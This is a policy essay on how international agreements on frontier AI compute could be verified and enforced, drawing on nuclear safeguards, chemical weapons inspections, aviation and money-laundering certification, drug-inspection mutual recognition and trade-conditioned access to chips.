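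Small differences between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material are normal, because instruments are imperfect and material can stick to the inside of pipes. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. Cameras and seals help inspectors see whether anyone moved material between visits.

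The same sum would work well for chips, which inspectors can count exactly. If the Canadian site started with 25,000 chips, received 1,000 and removed 400, it should have 25,600. If inspectors found 25,450, the operator would have to explain what happened to the other 150. But a count wouldn't reveal a secret training run, because the chips, unlike diverted plutonium, would still be there and look the same afterwards. Inspectors therefore also need the accounts of chip-hours.

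Material accounting covers only what a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it also declare uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make key equipment. Inspectors can visit any place on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there, and can take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

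An AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol would need to require declarations from chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers, and give inspectors the right to visit undeclared buildings. More than 140 countries have brought the nuclear protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in February 2021.

Good evidence of a violation does not guarantee inspectors entry. In 1992, IAEA samples indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

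### Managed access and unused challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how inspectors can enter a private factory without learning all its secrets. Under managed access, the factory can cover equipment, log off computers and put away confidential papers. It can limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, so inspectors don't learn the recipe for a legal product. Inspectors may also have to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host country withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

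A data centre operator could cover the names of other customers, turn off screens and let inspectors pick which servers to open. If it refused to show them a group of chips, it could offer power readings and network records for those chips instead.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have made thousands of routine visits this way. The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

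No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country that did might have to reveal how its spies learned about the site, and it would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused country might also retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. Members usually prefer to raise their suspicions privately first. The long disuse has probably made them more reluctant, because the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which weakens the rule for everyone else.

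Challenge inspections would also be slow. The host country can take up to 108 hours (4.5 days) after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, far longer than a developer needs to copy a model to another country.

An AI agreement could make short-notice visits routine. If every large data centre received at least one unannounced visit a year, and a lottery chose some for a second, a regulator could schedule a second visit to a suspicious site without publicly accusing anyone. Inspectors would still need a separate right to enter undeclared buildings, and using that right would remain awkward.

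### What the technical studies consider ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce each method. A selection is below.

| Method | What it would show | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored entrances and fences | Whether chips enter or leave a data centre | Under 2 years |
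| Power and network sensors | Whether chips' activity fits the declared work | 1–3 years |
| Timed signals to distant servers | A chip's approximate location | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's records are true | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Sensitive checks without leaking a model | 1–6 years |
| Secure monitoring device attached to each chip | Whether the chip follows agreed rules | 2–5 years |

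These are rough guesses, and the authors say they have low confidence in most of them. They also assume political determination comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, which no government has yet shown on AI. *Summary*, published in March 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still held that inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately, while secure chips needed more work. The estimates also came from a team at MIRI, which wants to stop the development of much more powerful AI, so *Summary* does not independently confirm them.

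Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips used to answer users' questions mostly send out text. A data centre with fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups could run finished models but would struggle to train a large new one. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had changed the cables.

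Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, suggest using six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If inspectors had all six, anyone breaking the rules would have to evade all of them. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three, which are technical, until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper, which had not been peer reviewed, covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

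Experts disagree widely about monitoring through the chips themselves. At one extreme, the UN board heard that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and at the other, that it was impossible. Governments would therefore be unwise to make an agreement depend on it. They could start with a register, visits and interviews, and pay for trials of other methods in data centres whose owners volunteer.

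### The enforcement breaking point

Every method also works only above a certain level of compute. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call this level the method's "enforcement breaking point". As algorithms improve, a rule may have to cover smaller training runs, and at some size inspectors can no longer find the sites that could perform them.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. Monitoring known chips works about as well in small groups as in large ones, though watching more sites costs more. Newly made chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The bottlenecks in production include TSMC, the three companies that make the high-speed memory, and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing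 machines. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the sites get smaller.

By one estimate, satellites can reliably find data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings and use no more power than many other businesses. The table applies that limit to training runs of 90 days at 40% utilisation.

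| Size of run | H100s needed at one site | Could satellites find an unconcealed site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 320 | Probably not |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 3,200 | Not reliably |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 32,000 | Yes |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 320,000 | Yes |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and South Korea, but not a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed proposed international agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a set size, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. To enforce the strictest of these limits, inspectors would have to find sites with a few hundred chips.

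The limit could soon matter for more capable models too. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, just under a third of 10^26. If training algorithms keep getting two to six times more efficient each year, then in about 8 to 20 months such a site could train, in the same 90 days, a model with capabilities that take 10^26 FLOP today.

The figure of 10,000 chips is uncertain. It comes largely from one public computer program for recognising data centres, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure also assumes that the owner has not tried to hide the site. The paper does not rule out that owners could conceal sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though it says the largest would be difficult to hide. It also leaves open what governments should do when they find one.

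Hidden sites need chips, and many chips have no publicly known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for some 30 sites of 32,000 chips each.

Governments have good reason to start the register early. If they recorded every new chip from the factory onwards, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the register began. Each year of delay adds to the number of unrecorded chips.

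## Certifying national regulators and relying on their decisions

Few governments could afford to inspect every large data centre abroad or retest every foreign model. Most would have to rely on local regulators, and would need to know whether those regulators are competent and honest. Other industries check this in two ways. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body judges whether a country's regulatory system meets agreed standards. Under mutual recognition, regulators examine each other and then accept each other's inspections, tests or approvals in place of their own.

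### The proposal for an International AI Organization

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. No government has set one up. The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Members would limit trade in AI products and chips with uncertified countries.

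The authors sketch three kinds of licence that a country might have to require:

- **Models** trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^24 FLOP. The developer would describe the data, training method and hardware to its regulator before starting, and the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks.
- **Companies** that train such models. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
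- **Data centres** with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would account for every chip they buy, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

In the earlier example of a training run split between four countries, each site had 25,000 chips, so all four operators would need a licence and would have to report the run. Under the same illustrative figures, however, a data centre with 999 H100s would not need a licence, even though it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. The developer would still need the other two licences, but if it trained without them, the operator would have no duty to report it.

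Assessors would examine a country's laws and its ability to enforce them. They would probably also look at results, as assessors of money-laundering controls already do. The proposal assumes that the leading AI countries have begun to regulate, which was a reasonable guess in 2023 but has not happened in the United States. Assessors would have to refuse the United States a certificate today because it has no federal law to assess. The organisation could write standards that voluntary agreements would satisfy, but then foreign regulators would learn very little from its certificate.

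Certification could also start without the United States. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could begin and let others join later. That seems the better choice, although the first certificates would cover few of the most important developers.

Many countries could not afford their own specialist regulator. The IAIO could offer to monitor companies for them and leave each country to impose any penalties. Outsiders might also trust the IAIO's findings more than a country's own. Trager and colleagues cite a comparison by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who doubted that people would trust a lift if the only inspection notice came from the building's owner.

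Countries would disagree over who should control the board. The IAEA reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the authors suggest reserving seats for the countries most advanced in AI, with others for other countries, technical experts and civil society groups. Reserved seats might persuade the United States and China to join, but would also let them vote on their own certificates. The organisation could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the assessors' findings before the board votes and barring countries from voting on their own cases.

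### Why national regulators would deal with the companies

The proposal relies on national regulators rather than international inspectors mainly to protect industrial secrets. Anyone who inspects a frontier developer closely may learn about its algorithms and training methods, and an international team would include people from rival countries. If the home regulator does the inspection, the most sensitive details can stay in the country. A national regulator can also act at once, whereas the IAEA has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can delay a response.

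The organisation still learns some secrets under this arrangement. To set a sensible compute threshold, for instance, its experts need to know how much developers have improved their algorithms. A developer that had found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute would want to keep it from competitors. Trager and colleagues point out that regulators could estimate such gains from a model's training compute and test scores without seeing the algorithm.

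One proposal for handling more sensitive material follows the example of the IAEA, which began to use intelligence from member states after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The agency limited access to this intelligence to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and let governments brief its director general privately. A government could also recommend an AI standard without explaining its technical basis, though other countries would then have less reason to adopt it.

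Because of this secrecy, assessors can examine the regulator's paperwork more easily than they can observe its work. Two of the report's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, and large developers would have obvious reasons to prefer a familiar national regulator to foreign inspectors. The report's argument may still be right, but these interests are a reason to let assessors choose a few company inspections and watch the national regulator carry them out. The assessors could observe how its staff ask questions and follow up the answers without reading the code themselves.

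### Aviation audits and American ratings

The closest model for the IAIO is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. It has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. Auditors check whether a state has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots, approving airlines and correcting problems. When a state cannot properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern".

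ICAO cannot ban an airline, so national authorities decide what to do about a bad result. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own rating programme since 1992. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the agency uses ICAO's standards to assess a country's ability to oversee its airlines. Before the US Transportation Department gives a foreign airline a permit, it asks the FAA to evaluate the authority that oversees that airline, and FAA inspectors usually visit the country.

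| | ICAO audits | FAA ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Who is assessed | All member states | Countries whose airlines serve the United States or share flights with American airlines |
| Assessors | International auditors | American inspectors |
| Result | A score, plus any significant safety concern | Category 1 (meets ICAO standards) or Category 2 (does not) |
| Direct consequence | Publication and help with improvements | Category 2 airlines may keep existing American flights but not add any |

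The FAA used three categories until 2000, when it merged the lower two, according to its 2022 notice about the programme. A Category 2 rating means an authority falls short in areas such as technical expertise, trained staff, records or inspections. Malaysia held Category 1 from 2003 until 2019, when the FAA downgraded it after a new assessment that April (FAA, 2019). The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Malaysia in Category 1 again and Bangladesh in Category 2. Regulators can evidently lose a good rating and earn it back, but AI regulators would need checks much more often than every sixteen years.

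The two systems can reach different results about the same country. ICAO published a significant safety concern about Thailand in June 2015, partly because officials had approved airlines without checking them properly. The FAA downgraded Thailand from Category 1 that December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and reexamined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017. The FAA did not restore the Category 1 rating until April 2025, seven and a half years later. The assessments covered different matters, so the results did not directly contradict each other, but a country could reasonably ask which judgement other governments should follow.

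American ratings also invite suspicion because a downgrade stops foreign competitors from adding flights. The shared ICAO standards offer some protection, since the downgraded country can compare the FAA's findings with a published rule and an international audit. An AI supervisor in Washington could also rely on shared standards and international audits. A rating based only on American rules would be harder to defend, especially if the downgraded country had a successful AI company.

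Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. Aviation became far safer, but the comparison does not separate the effect of ICAO from that of jet engines, radar and better training. ICAO's history is stronger evidence that national regulators can share minimum standards for decades without giving up control of their own airlines.

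### Public lists for money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, puts more pressure on countries through publicity. It issues 40 recommendations on stopping criminals and terrorists from moving money. It has about 40 members, but most other countries have promised, through regional groups, to follow its recommendations.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describe how an evaluation proceeds:

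1. At least six months before a visit, FATF's secretariat agrees a timetable with the country, which sends in its laws and other evidence.
2. A team of about five experts from other countries studies the evidence. It includes legal, financial and law enforcement specialists.
3. The team visits for about ten working days to see whether the system works in practice.
4. The team and the country discuss a draft report, and outside reviewers comment on it. This takes at least 27 weeks.
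5. FATF's full membership debates the report and has the final say on its wording.

A full evaluation, including preparation, the visit and the report, takes more than a year. Frontier models change much faster than that, so an AI certifier would have to update its findings between full evaluations.

FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" if they promise reforms, or on its "black list" if they make too little progress. It updates both lists three times a year. The grey list does not forbid any payments, but banks use it to decide which customers to check more closely. Some banks also end their relationships with banks in the listed country, because regulators may fine them for failing to detect illegal payments.

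#### Effects on laws

Countries have changed their laws quickly since FATF started its present system of lists in 2010. Julia Morse, a political scientist, said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009 and more than 100 did about six years later. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) attributes much of the change to international banks, which moved money away from listed countries. Banks in those countries often lobbied for the new laws.

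The most serious objection to this kind of certification is that a country can pass the required laws without enforcing them. Trager and colleagues note that 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The same FATF review found that many countries still struggled to put their laws into effect.

Three other political scientists, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International rules required these firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in rich countries complied less often than those in tax havens. The experiment is more than a decade old, but assessors could use its method for AI by posing as a new developer and trying to rent thousands of chips without a licence. This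 would test the regulator's rules better than a questionnaire.

#### Effects on money

Researchers disagree about whether listing does much harm to a country's economy. Morse's statistical model linked listing to a drop of about 14% in cross-border lending between banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) questioned this result in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*. They pointed out that missing data had cut Morse's sample from 47 countries to 10. When they used 135 countries, including 88 that FATF had never listed, the effect shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no systematic harm to portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They argue that banks already have many other lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers.

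Two other studies do find a cost. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used machine learning to choose which other economic factors to control for and found a large fall in capital inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They compared quarterly flows around the time of listing and checked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision.

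Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list. The harm was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries open to trade. The data leave out informal transfers and cryptocurrency, so some of the money may have moved through those channels instead.

The newer study suggests that listing more likely than not has a real financial cost, at least for countries that depend on foreign banks. But the disagreement matters less for legislation than it might seem, because Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that governments change their laws out of fear of the lists, whether or not the fear is justified. An AI list might therefore get laws passed even if its financial effects were small. But once governments learned that being listed cost little, they would have less reason to pay for the inspectors who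 enforce those laws.

#### Politics

The lists also attract accusations of political bias. The United States pushed for FATF to put Pakistan on the grey list in 2018, and India's foreign minister later claimed credit for keeping it there. But Pakistan had real weaknesses, and it left the list in 2022 after completing 34 agreed reforms. FATF has also listed some of its own members, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

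Clear criteria partly answer this objection. A country becomes eligible for listing once it has a certain number of failing grades, which makes it harder to single out an enemy with a good record. The criteria do less to stop members from protecting an ally, because governments still negotiate over the report and the listing. For AI, the hardest case would be a powerful country with leading developers and weak laws. If the IAIO certified that country to keep it on the board, regulators elsewhere should stop relying on its certificates.

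### How America and Europe came to accept each other's drug inspections

Medicines regulators took a slower route that depended much less on public pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European regulators inspect drug factories for hygiene, reliable equipment and accurate records, and for years they often inspected the same ones. A 1998 agreement on drug factories was supposed to end the duplication after a three-year trial, but the two sides never finished assessing each other and the agreement did not take effect.

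| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The EU and the United States sign the first agreement |
| 2012 | Congress gives the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections |
| May 2014 | The two sides start a new round of assessments |
| March 2017 | They agree revised terms |
| June 2017 | The European Commission accepts the FDA's inspections |
| November 2017 | The FDA accepts inspections by the first eight EU countries |
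| July 2019 | The FDA accepts the last of the 28 |

Each EU country has its own inspectors, so the FDA assessed the countries one by one. European regulators already audited each other, and they invited the FDA to watch. The FDA first watched an audit in Sweden, where British and Norwegian auditors examined the Swedish inspectors. By March 2017 FDA staff had observed 13 more audits. They also studied each country's laws, inspection reports, staff training and rules on conflicts of interest. European officials assessed the FDA in turn.

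The second attempt took a little over five years, and the whole effort took 21. The second attempt succeeded partly because the FDA could accept eight countries while still assessing the others, whereas slow progress in the first attempt had held up everyone.

The regulators now normally use each other's reports on domestic factories instead of sending inspectors across the Atlantic. That became especially useful in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most of the FDA's foreign inspections. Either side can still inspect a factory itself if it has a reason. The agreement left out some products, such as human blood and plasma, and each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

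This is the most promising of the four systems for a small group of AI regulators. They could rely on each other for simple facts, such as the number of chips at a site, while each decided for itself whether a model was safe. Britain, Canada and Japan could watch one another inspect data centres and begin with whichever regulator was ready first. They would first need the legal power to inspect, which none of them has for this purpose.

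AI regulators would also start from a weaker position than the FDA, whose inspectors and their foreign counterparts had followed similar written rules for decades before they agreed to rely on each other. Five years would be too long to wait in AI, but regulators could shorten the process by assessing one task at a time and renewing each acceptance every year or two.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

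Aircraft regulators had long relied on each other's decisions when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The US Federal Aviation Administration had approved the model in 2017. Regulators elsewhere had largely accepted its work after more limited reviews, as aviation agreements encourage them to.

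In both accidents, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings. During development, Boeing had raised the maximum distance the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA staff did not know the full extent of the change, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

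The FAA also let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Regulators had delegated checks this way for decades because manufacturers had more engineers and knew their aircraft better. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that some of these employees had faced undue pressure from the company. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

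Foreign regulators were thus relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. ICAO had scored the United States above 90% in a 2007 audit, but an audit of the whole regulatory system could not reveal what Boeing would leave out about one piece of software ten years later.

AI supervision could easily develop the same weakness. Developers run most of the tests on their own models and know more about those models than any government does. If a home regulator accepted a developer's test results and ten foreign regulators accepted the home regulator's decision, eleven governments would appear to have approved the model, though all of them would be relying on the developer's own tests.

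An independent check can reduce the risk considerably. If the home regulator misses one dangerous flaw in ten and a second regulator, working separately, misses three in ten, together they would miss only 3% of flaws (0.10 × 0.30). If the second regulator only read the first one's report, they would still miss close to 10%. The benefit also shrinks if both use the same tests, since they would tend to miss the same flaws.

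#### What regulators changed

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second crash, and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March. The regulators that relied on the FAA's decisions had kept their right to act on their own, and that right probably mattered more than any clause about cooperation.

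Other regulators were also more careful than the FAA about letting the aircraft fly again. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency did its own review and test flights before lifting its ban in January 2021. Canada approved the aircraft that month too, with an extra procedure for pilots, and China waited until December 2021. The European agency has since examined safety-critical parts of American aircraft more closely, instead of leaving them to the FAA.

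In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. It also gives the FAA more control over the company employees who work on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them. These reforms address the conflict of interest without ending delegation. The FAA still cannot employ enough engineers to check everything itself, and an AI regulator would face the same shortage.

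An AI agreement could apply these lessons from the start. The home regulator would tell its partners which tests its own staff had done and which it had left to the developer. Partners would repeat a few of the most important tests, and the developer would have to tell every partner about any major change to the model. Each country would keep the right to suspend a model at once, without first asking the home regulator to withdraw its approval.

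Capture by government requires separate safeguards, because a regulator may protect a national champion without any pressure from the company. Assessors could check whether the regulator's budget and senior appointments depend on the ministry that promotes the AI industry. Legal independence is worth requiring, but it cannot replace outside checks. Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's main duties in 1996, after a fatal crash, and the FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX still failed.

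### What assessors could certify before AI standards exist

The strongest objection to certifying national AI regulators now is that governments have not agreed on how to show that a frontier model is safe. An assessor could confirm that a regulator had applied its rules perfectly without knowing whether those rules protected anyone. Drug inspectors, by contrast, know what a clean factory looks like, and aircraft engineers have detailed rules for wings and engines. The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, but not how dangerous a model may be.

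Assessors could still judge whether the regulator can do its job. ICAO's audits cover eight elements of a working safety system, most of which have little to do with aircraft design. The right-hand column shows how each could apply to AI.

| ICAO element | Possible test for an AI regulator |
|---|---|
| Basic law | Can it compel developers and data centre operators to answer? |
| Detailed rules | Do the rules cover training for internal use? |
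| Organisation | Is it independent of the ministry that promotes AI companies? |
| Qualified staff | Can its own staff test a model and check a compute record? |
| Guidance and tools | Does it have secure computers and written test methods? |
| Licensing | Did it check recent applicants before approving them? |
| Surveillance | Does it make unannounced visits? |
| Resolving problems | Did developers correct the faults it found, and how quickly? |

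The tests for licensing, surveillance and resolving problems require evidence of past work, which makes it harder for a regulator to pass just by having the right rules on paper. A new regulator would have little evidence for these three tests, so assessors could give it a provisional rating and reassess it after its first inspections.

The certificate would have to be specific about what it covered. For example, the IAIO could certify that a regulator is able to count chips and investigate incidents, and the regulator's partners could then rely on it for those tasks. If the IAIO instead called a whole country "safe for AI", a developer there could use the label to reassure customers about models that nobody knows how to certify.

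## Using access to chips and markets to secure compliance

A country that failed an assessment by the proposed International AI Organization would have little reason to improve unless it lost something by failing. Governments could impose that loss by making market access conditional, allowing trade in AI products, chips or computing services only with countries or firms that meet agreed rules. FATCA, a US tax law, worked similarly by letting foreign banks keep their full American income only if they reported their American customers.

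| Access | Who can withhold it | Whom it hurts most | How soon it hurts | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Countries that make the chips or the machines for producing them | Countries that are building data centres | Over months or years | Smuggled or home-made chips |
| Cloud computing | Countries where the cloud company or its data centre is | Developers without enough chips of their own | Within a day | Renting through a front company |
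| Customers | Any country with a large market | Developers that sell abroad | When sales stop | Selling elsewhere or using the model internally |

A chip ban works slowly because chips already delivered keep running. A country that owned 100,000 H100s when its suppliers cut it off could still train a model at today's frontier scale. But if the largest training runs keep growing at their recent pace, a year later the same chips could do only about a fifth of the computation a frontier run would need.

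Suppliers could also use the same access as a reward, giving countries with good regulators faster licences, larger quotas or cheaper computing for their universities. Rewards cause less resentment than bans, and they give a country more to lose if it breaks the rules.

### An import bar that members must enforce

The certification proposal by Trager and colleagues has two trade measures. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Each member would enforce these measures through its own law, so the organisation would not need its own customs officers or courts.

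Trade bans usually suffer from free riding, because each member wants the others to stop trading with the offender while its own companies keep selling. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after a notice period, a country should have to write the trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country could then lose its own certificate. This would reverse the usual coordination problem, since governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

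Suppose a member would gain 1 unit from trading with an uncertified country and lose 10 units if it lost its own certificate. The member would do better to enforce the ban on such trade if it thought breaking the ban carried more than a 10% chance of losing its certificate. The arrangement is weaker when several large members break the ban together, because the rest would have to cut off much of their own trade to punish them.

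The scheme would also be difficult to start. The United States could not yet qualify for a certificate, so a small group of countries that banned AI from every uncertified country would cut its own businesses off from most of the leading models. The group could start with a narrower ban, for example on government purchases of new models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and widen it as more countries qualified.

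The ban would also be hard to apply to physical goods. A customs officer can recognise a chip but cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design a car. Members would do better to focus on the models themselves and the cloud services that offer them.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had certified that country's rules for frontier AI. He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and all parties agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology. The agency would likewise check compliance and promote research and wider access to AI.

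He would introduce the agreement in four phases:

1. Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique number, and governments record its owner in a registry.
2. Governments follow each chip from one owner to the next and check some at random.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips.
4. Members make imports depend on compliance with the agency's safety rules.

The safety condition comes last because suppliers have to know where the chips are before they can enforce it. But governments that spent years on the first three phases might end up with a system for tracking chips but no safety rules. They could avoid this by agreeing on the first few safety conditions, such as notice of large training runs, before the registry opens.

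Belfield would apply the same idea to companies. A government could let a developer accumulate enough chips for a frontier run only if the developer accepted supervision. Any country with large data centres could do this under its own law, without waiting for the international agency. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build.

### How large the threat has to be

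A simple calculation shows what would deter a government from breaking the rules. Suppose it gains 4 units from lax rules, perhaps because developers move there, and loses 10 if its partners exclude it. It keeps the gain in either case. If the chance of detection and exclusion is *p*, its expected result is 4 − 10*p*. That is negative only if *p* is above 40%. In general:

**required chance = gain from lax rules ÷ loss from exclusion**

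| Situation | Loss if excluded | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Partners add a reward worth 2 units, which an excluded country loses | 12 | Above 33% |
| All partners apply the full penalty | 10 | Above 40% |
| The country can replace some of what it loses | 6 | Above 67% |
| Partners apply only half the penalty | 5 | Above 80% |
| Partners apply 40% of the penalty or less | 4 or less | No chance is high enough |

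A violation leads to a penalty only if inspectors find it and partners then agree to act. If the chance of detection is 70% and the chance of agreement after detection is 50%, the chance of a penalty is only 35%. Better inspections would raise that chance, but settling the penalty in advance could raise it as much, because partners would not have to negotiate after each violation.

The units are invented, and no government could measure its own gains and losses this precisely. A government that expected a leading AI model to give it a lasting military advantage might value the gain at far more than 10, and a trade penalty of this size would not deter it. Conditional access is therefore more likely to secure compliance from countries that want to host data centres than from the two countries competing to lead.

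### Nuclear supply in return for inspections

The United States has tied nuclear exports to safeguards since the 1950s. American companies may export reactors and fuel only to countries that have a cooperation agreement with the US government. Many people call these "123 agreements", after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets their terms. Congress tightened the terms in 1978. A partner without nuclear weapons must now generally accept these conditions:

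- The IAEA can inspect all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers.
- The partner does not use American supplies for explosives or military purposes.
- It gets American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the material or passes it to another country.
- If it tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the material and equipment back.

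In 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant, which could have produced plutonium for bombs. The United States had threatened to withhold financing for South Korea's reactors and had hinted that the military alliance was at risk. An AI regulator might be able to restrict access to chips or markets, but it would rarely have a military alliance to use as further pressure.

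India kept receiving nuclear fuel despite refusing full inspections, because another supplier stepped in. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. A 1978 American law then required full inspections, which India refused, and American fuel supplies to its Tarapur power station ended. But in 1982 Washington agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. In 2008 the United States exempted India from the requirement and persuaded the other main nuclear suppliers to do the same, although India kept its military sites closed to inspectors. The suppliers did this because they valued trade and good relations with India more than the rule.

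After India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed in 1992 that importers without nuclear weapons should accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Coordination is easier for AI chip suppliers because there are fewer of them, but they would need a similar agreement before attaching safety conditions to sales.

The 2009 US nuclear cooperation agreement with the United Arab Emirates went further than American law required. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and was assured that it could seek better terms if the United States gave them to a neighbour. A country hosting AI data centres might accept strict supervision if given a similar assurance, since it would not want to lose investment to a neighbour with laxer terms.

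### The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with outsiders

The 1987 Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Negotiators worried that factories would move to countries that had not joined, so the treaty restricted trade with those countries in stages. From 1990 members banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. They also banned imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

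Members considered a third ban, on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that it was not feasible. The proposed ban on goods with AI in their supply chains would face the same problem, because a finished product seldom shows which model its makers used.

The protocol also let members trade with a non-member if they found that it was complying with the limits and had supplied the data to prove it. An AI agreement could likewise let members trade with a country whose rules were equally strict, even if that country did not want to join.

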